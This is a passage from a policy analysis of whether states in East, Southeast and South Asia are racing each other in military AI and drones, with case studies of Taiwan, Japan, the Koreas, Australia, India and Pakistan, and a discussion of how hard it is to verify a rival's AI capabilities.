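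Taiwan has reasons besides China to spend more on military drones. Washington has pressed it to increase spending, and Lai has willingly agreed. The government also cited the war in Ukraine in arguing that the drones were urgent, as AsiaOne reported in *Taiwan president pushes $8b military drone bill ahead of crucial vote* (2026). Koo promised that the special budget would create about 90,000 jobs, and the KMT's leader in parliament wants Taiwan to become a global centre of drone manufacturing. An earlier programme worth NT$44.2 billion covered about 100,000 drones, of which only 48,750 were for defence, according to Joe O'Connor of the Taiwan Security Monitor. The armed forces are also short of people. Taipei Times reported that volunteers had fallen below 80% of the target and that conscripts would probably number fewer than 80,000 in 2027.

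These pressures help explain why two parties that distrust Lai voted for drones at all and why they insisted on local production, but they do not explain the choice of weapon. Drones for sinking landing craft are of little use to Taiwan unless China invades. The purchases are therefore good evidence that Taiwan is responding to China, specifically to its ships, missiles and aircraft. Taiwan is countering the PLA rather than trying to match it, which it could not do because China's military spending is roughly nine times as large.

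### Why Taiwan is not a pure security dilemma

The contest over Taiwan is partly about sovereignty, so Beijing would object even to drones that could not reach the Chinese coast. Chinese law suggests that fear and ambition both play a part, which would make China both insecure and greedy in Charles Glaser's terms. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major events occur that would lead to its secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". Taiwan can avoid the first two conditions by not moving towards independence, so they are compatible with a China that mainly fears losing something. The third would allow Beijing to attack at a time of its choosing, even if Taiwan had changed nothing.

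The two governments also disagree about what the status quo is. Taiwan has governed itself for more than seventy years and is arming to keep doing so, which makes it a security seeker by the usual definition. When Lai announced the special budget, he called national sovereignty and democratic values "the very foundation of our nation", according to DW. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory, so it sees a president who talks this way while buying weapons as defending a separation that should not exist. Better information would not settle the disagreement, because each side already understands the other's position fairly well.

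Taipei and Washington can still make the two conditions about secession less likely to apply by stating, and showing, that they are not preparing for Taiwan to secede. Such assurances might matter a good deal if Beijing feared a declaration of independence. They would do little if Chinese leaders decided that they had waited long enough, and then Taiwan would need the drones.

Beijing's public statements do not show how much Taiwan's arms worry it. China's defence ministry called Taiwan's 2026 military exercises a "wasteful charade" that "stoked war panic". It might have said this because it felt threatened, or only because it wanted Taiwanese voters to resent the cost. Neither phrase refers to any PLA purchase made in response.

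### Japan's coastal shield

Japan's main autonomous programme, SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), would use uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines to defend the coast, particularly in the south-west, where Japan's islands run towards Taiwan. The defence ministry requested ¥128.7 billion for it in August 2025 (The Japan Times, 2025). By December the government's draft budget contained ¥100.1 billion for SHIELD, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). That is 22% less than the ministry requested and about 1% of the ¥9.04 trillion defence budget.

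The Japanese defense ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027, which begins in April, goes further. *Japan doubled defense spending to counter China* (Yamaguchi, 2026) describes plans for attack drones that Japan could launch from above or under the water and use alongside long-range missiles. The ministry also wants an AI platform to help commanders assess the battlefield and choose targets, and an "AI orchestrator" to select and run several AI systems together. It gave no price for any of these. *Japan Defense Ministry Eyes Record 8.9-T.-Yen Budget for FY 2027*, a Jiji Press report, notes that the published total of ¥8.89 trillion will therefore probably rise.

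Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) lists uncrewed equipment as one of the seven pillars of the build-up, but much of the money for it is not for AI. The largest uncrewed item that Shephard Media reports in *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline* is ¥292.2 billion for 17 SeaGuardians, large surveillance aircraft that crews fly from the ground. They would cost nearly three times what the draft 2026 budget gave SHIELD.

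Japan's total defence spending grew at the pace of an arms race for a time. Under a strategy adopted in 2022, the country doubled defence spending to about 2% of GDP in five years, which requires growth of about 15% a year. Growth has since slowed. Naval News' *Japan Approves Record Defense Budget for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) notes that the draft budget set a record for the twelfth year running but rose only 3.8%. Any budget that grows every year sets a record every year, so record budgets don't show that growth is accelerating. A new security strategy, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government planned to approve later in 2026, could speed up growth again.

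Japanese officials name China as a threat more readily than they once did. The defense budget request for fiscal 2026 cited military threats from North Korea and Russia as well as China, according to Naval News' *Japan requests largest-ever defense budget for fiscal year 2026*. American calls for higher spending and the example of Ukraine also influenced the request.

The best alternative explanation for Japan's adoption of military AI is a shortage of recruits. Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, and so are its armed forces. The defence ministry's first basic policy on AI, published in July 2024, presented the technology partly as a way to cope with this. It named seven areas for AI, from target detection and command to office work, several of which would save labour regardless of the adversary. Officials still make the same argument for drones.

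The threat from China seems to determine how much Japan buys and where it puts it, while a shortage of people affects how many people each system needs. The shortage can explain why Japan wants a drone where it might once have wanted a crewed patrol aircraft, but not why the defence budget doubled or why so many of the new weapons are going to the islands nearest Taiwan. It also doesn't explain the ministry's plan for submarine-launched hypersonic missiles, because submarines need highly trained crews. Japan would also have much less use for underwater attack drones without a growing Chinese navy nearby.

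China has officially responded by accusing Japan of "new militarism". In January 2026 it also banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military, after Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China was punishing that statement, not responding to SHIELD, but the ban affects drones because Chinese imports dominate Japan's commercial drone market. Japan's latest budget request includes money for state-owned weapons factories that private firms would run. The factories are meant to reduce the risk of shortages when suppliers leave the industry, and Chinese export bans give Tokyo another reason to want them.

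### North and South Korea

In December 2022, five North Korean drones crossed the border, and one entered the edge of the no-fly zone around the presidential office in Seoul. South Korea failed to shoot any down. It sent its own drones into the North the same day and set up a Drone Operations Command nine months later. In October 2024, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang to scatter leaflets.

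Both Koreas have continued their military buildup since. Kim Jong Un watched tests of attack drones in August 2024 and ordered their mass production that November. In March 2025 North Korean state media reported that he had inspected new attack drones equipped with AI and wanted to give uncrewed systems and AI top priority. In September 2025 South Korea's defence ministry announced a plan to train "500,000 drone warriors", which would in effect teach every soldier to fly a drone. South Korea's defence budget for 2026 rose by about 7.5% to roughly 66 trillion won, an increase above the rate Wallace treated as normal but below his threshold.

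The two Koreas' small attack drones are the clearest case of matching in the region. Each side names the other as an enemy, and the 2022 incursion and the new command were close together in time. Seoul also has countermeasures, such as a laser that shoots drones down. The case for matching in AI is much weaker, because outsiders have not been able to examine North Korea's software and a state that wants to look modern has a strong incentive to claim in press releases that it uses AI.

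The war in Ukraine may also explain more of North Korea's drone programme than South Korea's actions do. From late 2024, thousands of North Korean soldiers fought for Russia in its Kursk region, where Ukrainian drones killed many of them. The survivors learned how to fight under drones. Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in 2025 that Russia had also agreed to help North Korea produce long-range attack drones of the type it uses against Ukrainian cities. North Korea might well have accepted that help even if South Korea had never bought a drone. But the weapons now threaten South Korea whatever the reason for them, so it may have to respond even if its own actions did not prompt the programme.

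South Korea has a demographic reason to automate its military. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to about 450,000 people in mid-2025, mainly because there are fewer young men to conscript. They face a North Korean military with more than a million soldiers.

Brian Waidelich of the Center for Naval Analyses told the Singapore workshop that South Korea seems to have adopted military AI faster than Japan, though both face similar regional threats, ageing populations and doubts about American protection. Seow reports that Waidelich credits South Korea's more centralised decisions, its use of demonstration units to test equipment before the wider force adopts it, and its firmer numerical targets. Japan's memory of its militarist past may also slow it down. If this is right, neither fear nor a lack of recruits determines how fast a country adopts military AI, which is much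 the same pattern as in the United States. But the threats to the two countries are less alike than Waidelich suggests, because Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery while Japan is separated from its adversaries by sea.

### Australia, AUKUS and the view from Beijing

Australia has gone further than most of its neighbours in turning projects on autonomous military systems into funded programmes. Boeing's Australian branch builds the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. In December 2025 a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile, and the government announced about A$1.4 billion for more aircraft and further development. Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine from the American company Anduril. In September 2025 the government committed A$1.7 billion over five years to buy dozens of them for surveillance and strikes. For comparison,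 the whole defence budget for 2025–26 was about A$59 billion.

Australian strategy documents criticise Chinese coercion and military growth but avoid calling China an enemy. Long-range undersea drones such as Ghost Shark are well suited to a conflict in the western Pacific, and also to a country with a huge coastline, a small population and trouble recruiting sailors. Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft, is partly an attempt to revive an aircraft industry that could sell abroad. China is probably the main reason for Ghost Shark and one of several reasons for Ghost Bat.

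AUKUS, the 2021 security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, is best known for its plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers shared technology, including AI and autonomy. In a 2023 trial in England, the three countries' drones flew as one group and searched for military targets, and teams exchanged and retrained AI models during the flight. The partners have also worked on shared algorithms for processing sonar data from their submarine-hunting aircraft. When the pact was announced, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said it would intensify an arms race.

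Chinese planners have trouble telling projects like these apart. Suppose China has 100 undersea drones, and the United States, Japan, Australia and Taiwan each buy 100. Each of the four believes it has only matched China. Chinese planners cannot rule out fighting all of them together, so they count 400 and order 300 more. Each of the four then finds itself outnumbered four to one. All five governments wanted equality and disagreed only about whether to count the four fleets together.

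The planners would have some reason to add the four forces together. Anduril makes both Ghost Shark and the Altius drones Taiwan is buying. Allied forces train together and share intelligence, and a common AI network could let one country's sensors find targets for another's missiles. But the planners could easily overcount. Taiwan has no defence treaty with any of the others, and in July 2025 Australian ministers declined to commit in advance to joining a war over the island.

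The allies are unlikely to correct China's impression that they would respond together, because they hope it will deter China. But the same impression gives China a reason to arm against all of them. An AI project that ties allied forces closely together therefore deters China more than a separate national project would, but also alarms it more.

*Strategic Alignment or Sovereign AI?* (Kim, 2025) describes the allies' choice between relying on an American-led technology bloc and building "sovereign" AI at home. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan are all doing some of each. South Korea has promised to buy 10,000 advanced chips for national computing, and Taiwan supports a domestic language model called FoxBrain. Japan's defence ministry is considering American AI, Japanese AI or a combination for its new command platform. Home-grown systems would probably make the allies look only a little less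 like one force while American troops are based in Japan and South Korea.

Mae Chow and Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy argued at the Singapore workshop that progress in China's military AI makes Chinese policy circles feel more confident and the United States and its allies feel more threatened. Another participant, Daniel Balazs, pointed to a Chinese argument that the same progress is stabilising because it prevents the United States from dominating the region unchecked. Both claims can be true, and together they describe a security dilemma.

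### Southeast Asia and the states that lagged

Southeast Asia is the best evidence against a region-wide race in military AI. The Philippines has the most obvious reason to join one, since Chinese coast guard ships regularly block and ram its vessels in the South China Sea. Its best-known autonomous equipment is a small number of uncrewed surface vessels that the United States supplied in 2024 to watch those waters. They are suited to the threat, but they are American aid and far too few to worry the PLA. Vietnam has a similar dispute with China and a more capable industry, in which the army-owned company Viettel develops drones, but Hanoi seldom names China as the reason for its purchases.

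Singapore has the most advanced armed forces in Southeast Asia and no territorial dispute with China. It created a separate digital and intelligence service in 2022, and in 2025 its navy began patrolling the Singapore Strait with uncrewed vessels that steer themselves around other ships. Both moves would make sense without a Chinese threat, because Singapore expects its pool of conscripts to shrink by about a third and has to watch its sea lanes for pirates and terrorists. Its defence budget rose by about 12% in 2025, which meets Wallace's test for abnormal growth, but officials attributed part of the increase to projects delayed by the pandemic.

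Indonesia agreed in 2025 to build Turkish drones at home, including dozens of Bayraktar TB3s. It has thousands of islands to patrol and wants to develop its arms industry, but its defence spending is very low for the size of its economy.

Glanzel (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regional Security in the Western Pacific*, found that most of the region was failing to keep up with the United States and China. Spending on defence AI lagged, few policies encouraged armed forces to adopt it, and few regional partnerships existed. Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had what Glanzel called "rough and early-stage sketches" of a legal framework. New Zealand, Vietnam and the Philippines seemed almost indifferent to the security side of AI. Glanzel, a lawyer, considered this neglect dangerous, but it is reassuring about the risk of an arms race, because states that were racing would be unlikely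 to neglect the technology.

Glanzel's description still seems broadly right for Southeast Asia, apart from Singapore, but it is out of date for Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Since 2024 Australia has signed production contracts, Japan has put SHIELD in its budget, South Korea has begun training drone operators in large numbers, and Taiwan has passed a law for buying drones. Even so, SHIELD accounts for only about 1% of Japan's defence budget, and Taiwan's parliament left the AI decision modules out of the special budget. The region is splitting into a few wealthy states close to China or North Korea that are investing quickly and a larger group that is not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an arms race that involves every state.

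### Scoring the cases

The table below compares these states on the four checks of timing, stated reasons, fit and other explanations. A score of 2 means the evidence clearly points to a response to the rival, 1 means it partly does, and 0 means it hardly does. A high score under "Hard to explain otherwise" means the purchases would make little sense without the rival. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably move by a point.

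The scores measure how likely it is that a state is responding to its rival, not how much it is buying, so the Philippines, with a handful of donated boats, scores as high as Japan. A high score also does not mean that the state is matching its rival's AI. Taiwan has the highest total, but it is almost entirely countering older kinds of weapons. The matching of drones is clearest in the two Koreas, but they score lower because the South's shortage of conscripts and the war in Ukraine could explain much of what they are doing.

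| State (and rival) | Timing | Stated reason | Fit | Hard to explain otherwise | Total out of 8 | Best other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taiwan (China)** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | US pressure and jobs |
| **Japan (China)** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Shortage of recruits |
| **Philippines (China)** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | American aid |
| **South Korea (North Korea)** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Fewer conscripts |
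| **Australia (China)** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | A long coast and a small population |
| **North Korea (South Korea)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | The war in Ukraine and Russian help |
| **Vietnam (China)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Domestic industry |
| **Indonesia (China)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Patrolling its islands |
| **Singapore (China)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fewer conscripts and security at sea |

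## India, Pakistan and China

China arms mainly with the United States in mind, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India, so a build-up in one rivalry can spread to the next. There is good evidence of this chain for aircraft and missiles, mixed evidence for drones and little for AI.

### How the chain works

According to Mirza and Mujahid (2025), in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, India acquired the Hammer, a French air-to-ground missile, after its soldiers clashed with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley in 2020, because the missile is accurate in mountains. India's Rafale fighters can also carry it against Pakistan, so Pakistan has to plan for a missile that India bought because of China.

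The chain also makes mutual restraint difficult for any two of the countries. Suppose India wants two-thirds as many long-range drones as China, and Pakistan wants half as many as India. If China has 300, India will have 200 and Pakistan 100. If China then increases its fleet to 450 in response to the United States, India will want 300 and Pakistan 150, although neither has done anything to the other.

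An agreement between India and Pakistan to stay at 200 and 100 drones would leave India with less than half as many as China. Pakistan could not compensate India for that, because it does not control what China buys. In an agreement with India, China would be reluctant to limit drones that it wants for a war with the United States. Even if it kept to a limit, it could sell more drones to Pakistan.

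In Richardson's equations, if reactions pass in only one direction along the chain, every country's arms level settles once the first country's does, because the first country does not react to the others. China spends far more than India and has less reason to respond to it. But India and Pakistan react to each other, so those two could in principle enter an arms race.

| 2025 | Military spending ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Growth in 2025 | Growth, 2016 to 2025 |
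|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 336 | 1.7% | 7.4% | 62% |
| **India** | 92.1 | 2.3% | 8.9% | 39% |
| **Pakistan** | 11.9 | 2.9% | 11% | 19% |

These figures come from SIPRI (2026), and the growth rates are adjusted for inflation. Over the nine years, India's spending grew by about 3.7% a year and Pakistan's by about 2%, both below what Wallace considered normal. Pakistan's growth passed his 10% threshold in 2025, but a single year of fast growth after a war is weak evidence of a race. The two countries also do not meet his condition of comparable capability. India's spending rose by about $7.5 billion in 2025, which was nearly two-thirds of Pakistan's total spending that year.

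A SIPRI (2026) fact sheet on arms transfers attributes India's arms imports to its tensions with both China and Pakistan. It also reports that between 2021 and 2025, China supplied 80% of Pakistan's major arms imports, and Pakistan received 61% of China's major arms exports.

### India's AI bodies and budgets

*Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), an order from India's Ministry of Defence, created the two bodies that oversee the country's military AI. The Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, sets the direction, and the Defence AI Project Agency runs projects and sets technical standards. The order gave the agency ₹1 billion (about US$14 million at the time) a year for five years and required the army, navy and air force to set aside the same amount each.

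That makes ₹4 billion a year. The ministry's task force had proposed ₹10 billion, according to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. ₹4 billion is about 0.06% of the 2025–26 defence budget, which the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, puts at ₹6.81 trillion. The order describes AI as a "force multiplier" and does not name a rival.

The five years have now passed. India publishes no total for its military AI spending, and its defence research budget, which the Press Information Bureau puts at ₹291 billion, covers everything from missiles to engines. Results have been slow. The title of the Indian Defence Industries article refers to projects at state-owned arms companies, which had finished fewer than half of those they started.

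Some of India's equipment is plainly meant for use against both Pakistan and China. Mirza and Mujahid count 140 AI-based surveillance systems along the two borders. The army received its first swarming drones in 2023. India also agreed to pay $4 billion for 31 American MQ-9B drones, which can fly for 40 hours, according to DroneXL (2025). The price is a third of Pakistan's annual military budget, but nearly half of the drones are for the navy, whose main concern in the Indian Ocean is China.

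Other Indian projects are not directed at a rival. In April 2026 the defence ministry was reportedly in advanced talks with Sarvam AI and other Indian start-ups about a ₹3 billion centre for military AI. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) links the plan to the dispute between the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic, which gave India a reason not to depend on foreign models.

### Pakistan's reliance on China and Turkey

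Pakistan's air force opened its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in August 2020, 18 months after the Indian order. In 2022 the army set up a Cyber Command that includes a centre for emerging technologies. The timing fits a response to India, but many armed forces were setting up AI units in those years. Pakistan publishes no budget for either centre. The only official sum Mirza and Mujahid report is about $1.67 million in 2018 for a civilian robotics centre spread across 13 universities.

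Pakistan and China agreed in 2018 to jointly build 48 Wing Loong II armed drones, and Pakistan also bought Chinese CH-4s. It received its first Akinci combat drones from Turkey in April 2023, and a state-owned company makes the Shahpar-II in Pakistan. Mirza and Mujahid describe many of Pakistan's drones as AI-enabled, but a drone needs only an ordinary autopilot to take off, follow a route and land by itself.

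In July 2026, Pakistani Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif called home-grown autonomous systems an integral part of national security (Pakistan Today, *PM says autonomous defence is integral to security*, 2026). Pakistan's dependence on China makes it hard to develop such systems at home. It also complicates India's planning, because India has to consider what China might sell Pakistan as well as what Pakistan already owns.

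### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly Indian tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two sides fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. They had never before used drones against each other on a large scale, according to *India and Pakistan's drone battles mark new arms race in Asia* (2025), a Reuters report published by Arab News and based on interviews with 15 people in the two countries.

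The types of drone used are fairly certain because the two sides' accounts support each other. Pakistani sources told Reuters that their forces used the Shahpar-II and the Turkish YIHA-III and Songar, and India recovered pieces of YIHAs. Sources in both countries said India used the Polish Warmate and the Israeli HAROP, which circles over an area and then dives onto a target. DroneXL reports that the HAROP can find and strike targets autonomously, but an operator can also choose its targets, and public accounts do not establish which method India used.

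Indian officials say that 300 to 400 Pakistani drones crossed the border at 36 places on the night of 8 May to probe India's air defences. Many of the guns India fired at them dated from the Cold War but had been linked to modern radars and communications. A Pakistani source denied that India shot down large numbers, though the raid appears to have done little damage. Pakistan used decoy radars to lure India's HAROP attack drones, or waited until they ran short of flying time and came low enough to shoot down.

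None of this required AI. The Integrated Air Command and Control System, which directed India's air defences, gathers data from many radars and passes it to guns, missiles and aircraft, and such a network can work without machine learning. The Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), the government's account published on 14 May, praises the network but names no AI tool that India used. It describes drones with "AI-driven decision-making" as the future.

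The Indian Army gave a different account at a briefing five months later, in October. It said that it had combined 23 software applications to give commanders a full picture of the battlefield, according to ThePrint. One collated electronic signals to identify Pakistani units, using a model that the army had trained on about 26 years of data. Another predicted the weather deep inside Pakistan up to 72 hours ahead, which helped the artillery aim at long range (Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025)).

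The army probably did use these tools, since many armed forces now have similar decision-support software. It is less clear how much they helped. The army said its modelling located guns and missile units with 94% accuracy, but that figure means little without knowing how many false locations the software produced. The briefing also promoted a military language model that the army wanted to introduce next. Official accounts of this conflict deserve some suspicion. The 14 May account said India had carried out its strikes without losing any assets, but before the end of the month India's top military officer admitted that it had lost aircraft.

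There is even less evidence about Pakistan's AI. Mirza and Mujahid write that "it is believed" that Pakistan made effective use of cognitive electronic warfare, in which AI adapts jamming to the enemy's signals, but they cite no source.

### What each side did next

Both governments concluded that they needed more drones and better defences against them.

| Buyer | Purchase or plan | Stage reached | Relation to the rival's forces |
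|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | $4.6 billion in emergency military purchases | Approved in May 2025, with only part of it for drones | Mixed |
| **India** | Up to $470 million for drones over one to two years | An industry forecast | Matching |
| **India** | $234 million to encourage drone production | Announced | Matching |
| **Pakistan** | Aircraft and missiles from China | Ordered in 2025 | Matching |
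| **Pakistan** | Chinese HQ-17AE air-defence system | On display by September 2026 | Countering |
| **Pakistan** | 100,000 small Turkish attack drones | Three-year agreement | Matching |

The forecast of $470 million is about three times what India spent before the conflict, but it came from Smit Shah of India's drone industry association, whose members would receive the money. The incentive programme is worth $234 million, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). India's government also raised its 2025 budget for military aircraft 50% above the original figure, and SIPRI says the conflict pushed up spending.

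SIPRI attributes most of the rise in Pakistan's spending to the new Chinese orders and payments on older contracts. The HQ-17AE is a short-range system, and The Star's *China’s HQ-17AE Shorad system to boost Pakistani drone defence* (2026) presents it mainly as protection against drones. It is well suited to the threat from India's HAROPs.

Hasnain's *Beyond Conventional War* dates Pakistan's agreement with Turkey to 18 September 2026. It covers 100,000 MERKÜT drones, 500 larger attack drones, 250 ground robots and 35 uncrewed helicopters, and provides for local production. The price and delivery dates are not public, according to K-News' *Пакистан закупит у Турции 100 тысяч дронов-камикадзе* (2026).

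The MERKÜT, a drone that a pilot steers through its camera, can fly up to 8 km and stay in the air for 20 to 30 minutes (Militarnyi's *Turkey to Supply Pakistan With 100,000 MERKÜT FPV Drones and Localize Production* (2026)). It could threaten Indian soldiers near the border but not Indian air bases. Nothing in its published specifications depends on AI. Hasnain, a retired Indian general, worries less about the military balance than about cheap drones spreading to the kind of irregular warfare that India accuses Pakistan of sponsoring.

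Both armies also made organisational changes, though neither change was mainly about AI. In July 2025 the Indian Army's chief announced drone platoons for infantry battalions, and the next month Pakistan announced a separate rocket force.

India's drone makers also depend on China for magnets and battery materials, so China could arm Pakistan and hold back Indian production at the same time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* observes that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, but Pakistan does not rely only on China. In September 2026, its army placed an initial order with an American company, Powerus (Geo News' *Pakistan Army, US drone maker Powerus sign MoU including initial order* (2026)).

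### Mirza and Mujahid's case for an AI arms race

Mirza and Mujahid, writing in the journal of the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, argue that India leads an AI arms race in South Asia and forces Pakistan to follow. They see this as a security dilemma and think AI also weakens stability. Nuclear weapons have kept the two countries from all-out war but not from smaller conflicts, and better uncrewed forces may make India more confident that it can win one. Faulty or ambiguous information from AI could then turn a small conflict into a larger one that nobody intended.

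Their evidence for an AI race is weak. They report that India will invest $1.25 billion in AI, rising to $5.1 billion by 2027, but these figures are for AI in general, not for the armed forces. They are also inconsistent about whether the race has begun.

They also apply the security dilemma to India and Pakistan without showing that it fits. They list three preconditions: anarchy, a build-up of power, and a lack of malicious intentions on both sides. They find mistrust, a build-up and nuclear deterrence, but never show that both sides lack malicious intentions. Pakistan disputes India's hold on Kashmir, and India believes that Pakistan sponsors attacks there. In Liff and Ikenberry's terms, this looks more like a type-2 setting, in which at least one side wants to change the status quo, though fear surely makes the conflict worse.

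The gap in resources makes a spending race less likely. Mirza and Mujahid recognise this, warning that India could exhaust Pakistan by drawing it into a costly competition and advising Pakistan to spend only on carefully chosen projects. Pakistan could still react by buying cheap drones and jammers, as a poorer country would if it could not afford more fighters. Its air force also wants drones partly to avoid risking its small number of advanced Chinese jets. Mirza and Mujahid also accept that India develops AI partly as a counterweight to China, so it would develop some of it even without Pakistan as a rival.

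The May 2025 conflict gives some support to both sides of the argument about stability. According to the SIPRI assessment quoted in The Tribune, India struck air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both countries took steps to avoid escalation. Walter Ladwig of King's College London told Reuters that the two governments seem to see drones as a way to apply pressure without immediately provoking a larger war. He also warned that they might send drones to places where they would not have risked a pilot. If drones make clashes less dangerous but more frequent, the overall risk could still rise.

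India and Pakistan have clearly been matching and countering each other's drones since May 2025, but their work on military AI looks more like parallel modernisation. India set up its AI council before Pakistan set up its AI centres, the council named no enemy, and the tools the Indian army described would be useful against either Pakistan or China. Pakistan's centres may be partly a response to India's council, but without budgets or records of what the centres have produced, the main evidence is that they came later. It is even harder to find evidence that India's military AI is a response to China's, since India's border sensors monitor Chinese troops and would be useful whether or not those troops had AI.

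## What rivals can learn about each other's military AI

Pakistan shot down some of India's HAROP attack drones in May 2025, so its engineers probably had wreckage to examine. They may still not have been able to tell whether the drones or their operators had picked the targets. An air force planning its defences needs to know this, because jamming works much better against a drone that depends on an operator than against one that finds its own target.

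Military AI makes Jervis's problem of distinguishability worse, because a rival often cannot tell what a weapon can do, let alone whether it is meant for defence or attack.

### What an outsider can and cannot see

Satellites can count the drones on an airfield, but the count is a poor guide to how many could attack at once. Suppose a country has 1,000 attack drones and 100 trained pilots. If every drone needs its own pilot, the country can send 100 at a time, which might be enough to harass a landing force. In January 2026 the PLA tested a drone swarm in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones, according to Chinese state television footage described in Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). With comparable software, five soldiers could send all 1,000. The airfield would look the same from space, so a rival could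 not tell a modest coastal defence from a force able to overwhelm its air bases.

Radio signals give a better clue, because a drone flown by a person has to exchange signals with a control station, and a rival can listen for them. But an autonomous drone can carry the same radio, and its owner might fly it by remote control in every exercise and keep the autonomous mode for war. A rival that had listened for years could then wrongly conclude that the drone can't cross a border and attack after losing contact with its base.

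Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, inspectors told one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons it gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, for which no comparable physical measurement exists. Researchers can partly work out how a neural network operates by studying its internals, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Software also changes much faster than missiles do, so an inspector who confirmed that a patrol drone had no attack mode could not rule out an update the next day that added one.

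Civilian AI makes a rival's military AI harder to assess because armed forces use it too, so a photograph of a data centre cannot show whether it is being used for military or civilian work. Elbaum (2026) says in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence.

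However, the commercial origins of military AI also make part of it unusually easy to inspect. Chinese officers can try out public American chatbots, while Soviet officers had no such access to American bombers. Public rankings also compare the two countries' models. On Arena, one such ranking, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, according to Stanford figures that Elbaum cites. Each government therefore has a fairly good idea of what the other's commercial models can do, but a poor idea of what the other's armed forces have built with them.

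Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that militaries gain an advantage from new technology mainly by building it into their training, doctrine and routines. If so, a spy who stole a copy of the PLA's targeting software would still not know how much it had improved the PLA. Outsiders can see some of these changes, such as new units and large exercises. Exercises also help a little in telling offensive from defensive preparations, since an army that practises using drones to cover a landing is probably preparing for more than coastal defence.

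### Secrecy, boasting and worst-case plans

Cautious military planners tend to overestimate a rival's forces when they have little intelligence about them. According to lecture slides from the physics institute ICTP, Americans in the 1950s knew little about Soviet forces and could not disprove speculation about them, so many came to believe in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap". Fear of a surprise attack pushed up military spending. The first American spy satellites, which began returning pictures in 1960, showed that Soviet nuclear forces had serious deficiencies. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, credits the two countries' satellites with ending the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. Photographs could not disprove an "AI gap" in the same way.

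Richardson's equations suggest how much such mistakes could matter. In the earlier example, two countries with a reaction strength of 0.4 settle at 20 units of arms each. If neither becomes greedier or more easily frightened, but each overestimates the other's arms by 20%, both behave as though their reaction strength were 0.48 and settle at 100 units each. If each overestimates by 30%, the effective reaction strength is 0.52 and their arms grow without limit.

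Governments that are uncertain about a rival's capabilities probably overestimate them more often than they underestimate them, because an overestimate mostly risks wasting money, while an underestimate risks losing a war. Underestimates can still happen, for example when a government dismisses real progress as propaganda.

A government that wants to deter a rival needs the rival to notice its AI. In March 2026 an official Chinese military website promoted an AI algorithm that is supposed to cover blind spots in the air defences of the frigate *Qinzhou*. Hicks's announcement of Replicator had a similar purpose, though the programme then fell short. A rival that believes such announcements may arm against forces that do not exist. The government that made the boast has little reason to correct the mistake, because that would weaken deterrence.

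Armed forces also exaggerate their weaknesses when they ask for money. A defence ministry may tell its legislature that it is falling behind while telling its rivals that it is ahead. The rivals hear both claims, and a cautious rival plans for the more alarming one.

### Two militaries that think they are behind

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a Georgetown University study, provides the best evidence of how Chinese experts see the competition. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI published between 2020 and 2022, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. Most of the experts he read thought the US military was ahead.

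Authors from a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Others complained that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and had little combat data for training AI because it had not fought a war for more than 40 years. They also criticised its sensors, testing and lack of common technical standards. Most of the scholars cited thought emerging technologies could make arms races and pre-emptive strikes more likely. They still seemed to favour developing military AI, because it offered China a chance to overtake the United States.

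Bresnick calls this an "inverse anxiety", because American experts increasingly worried that China had overtaken them. In October 2021, midway through the period he studied, the *Financial Times* reported that a former Pentagon software chief believed the United States had already lost the AI contest to China.

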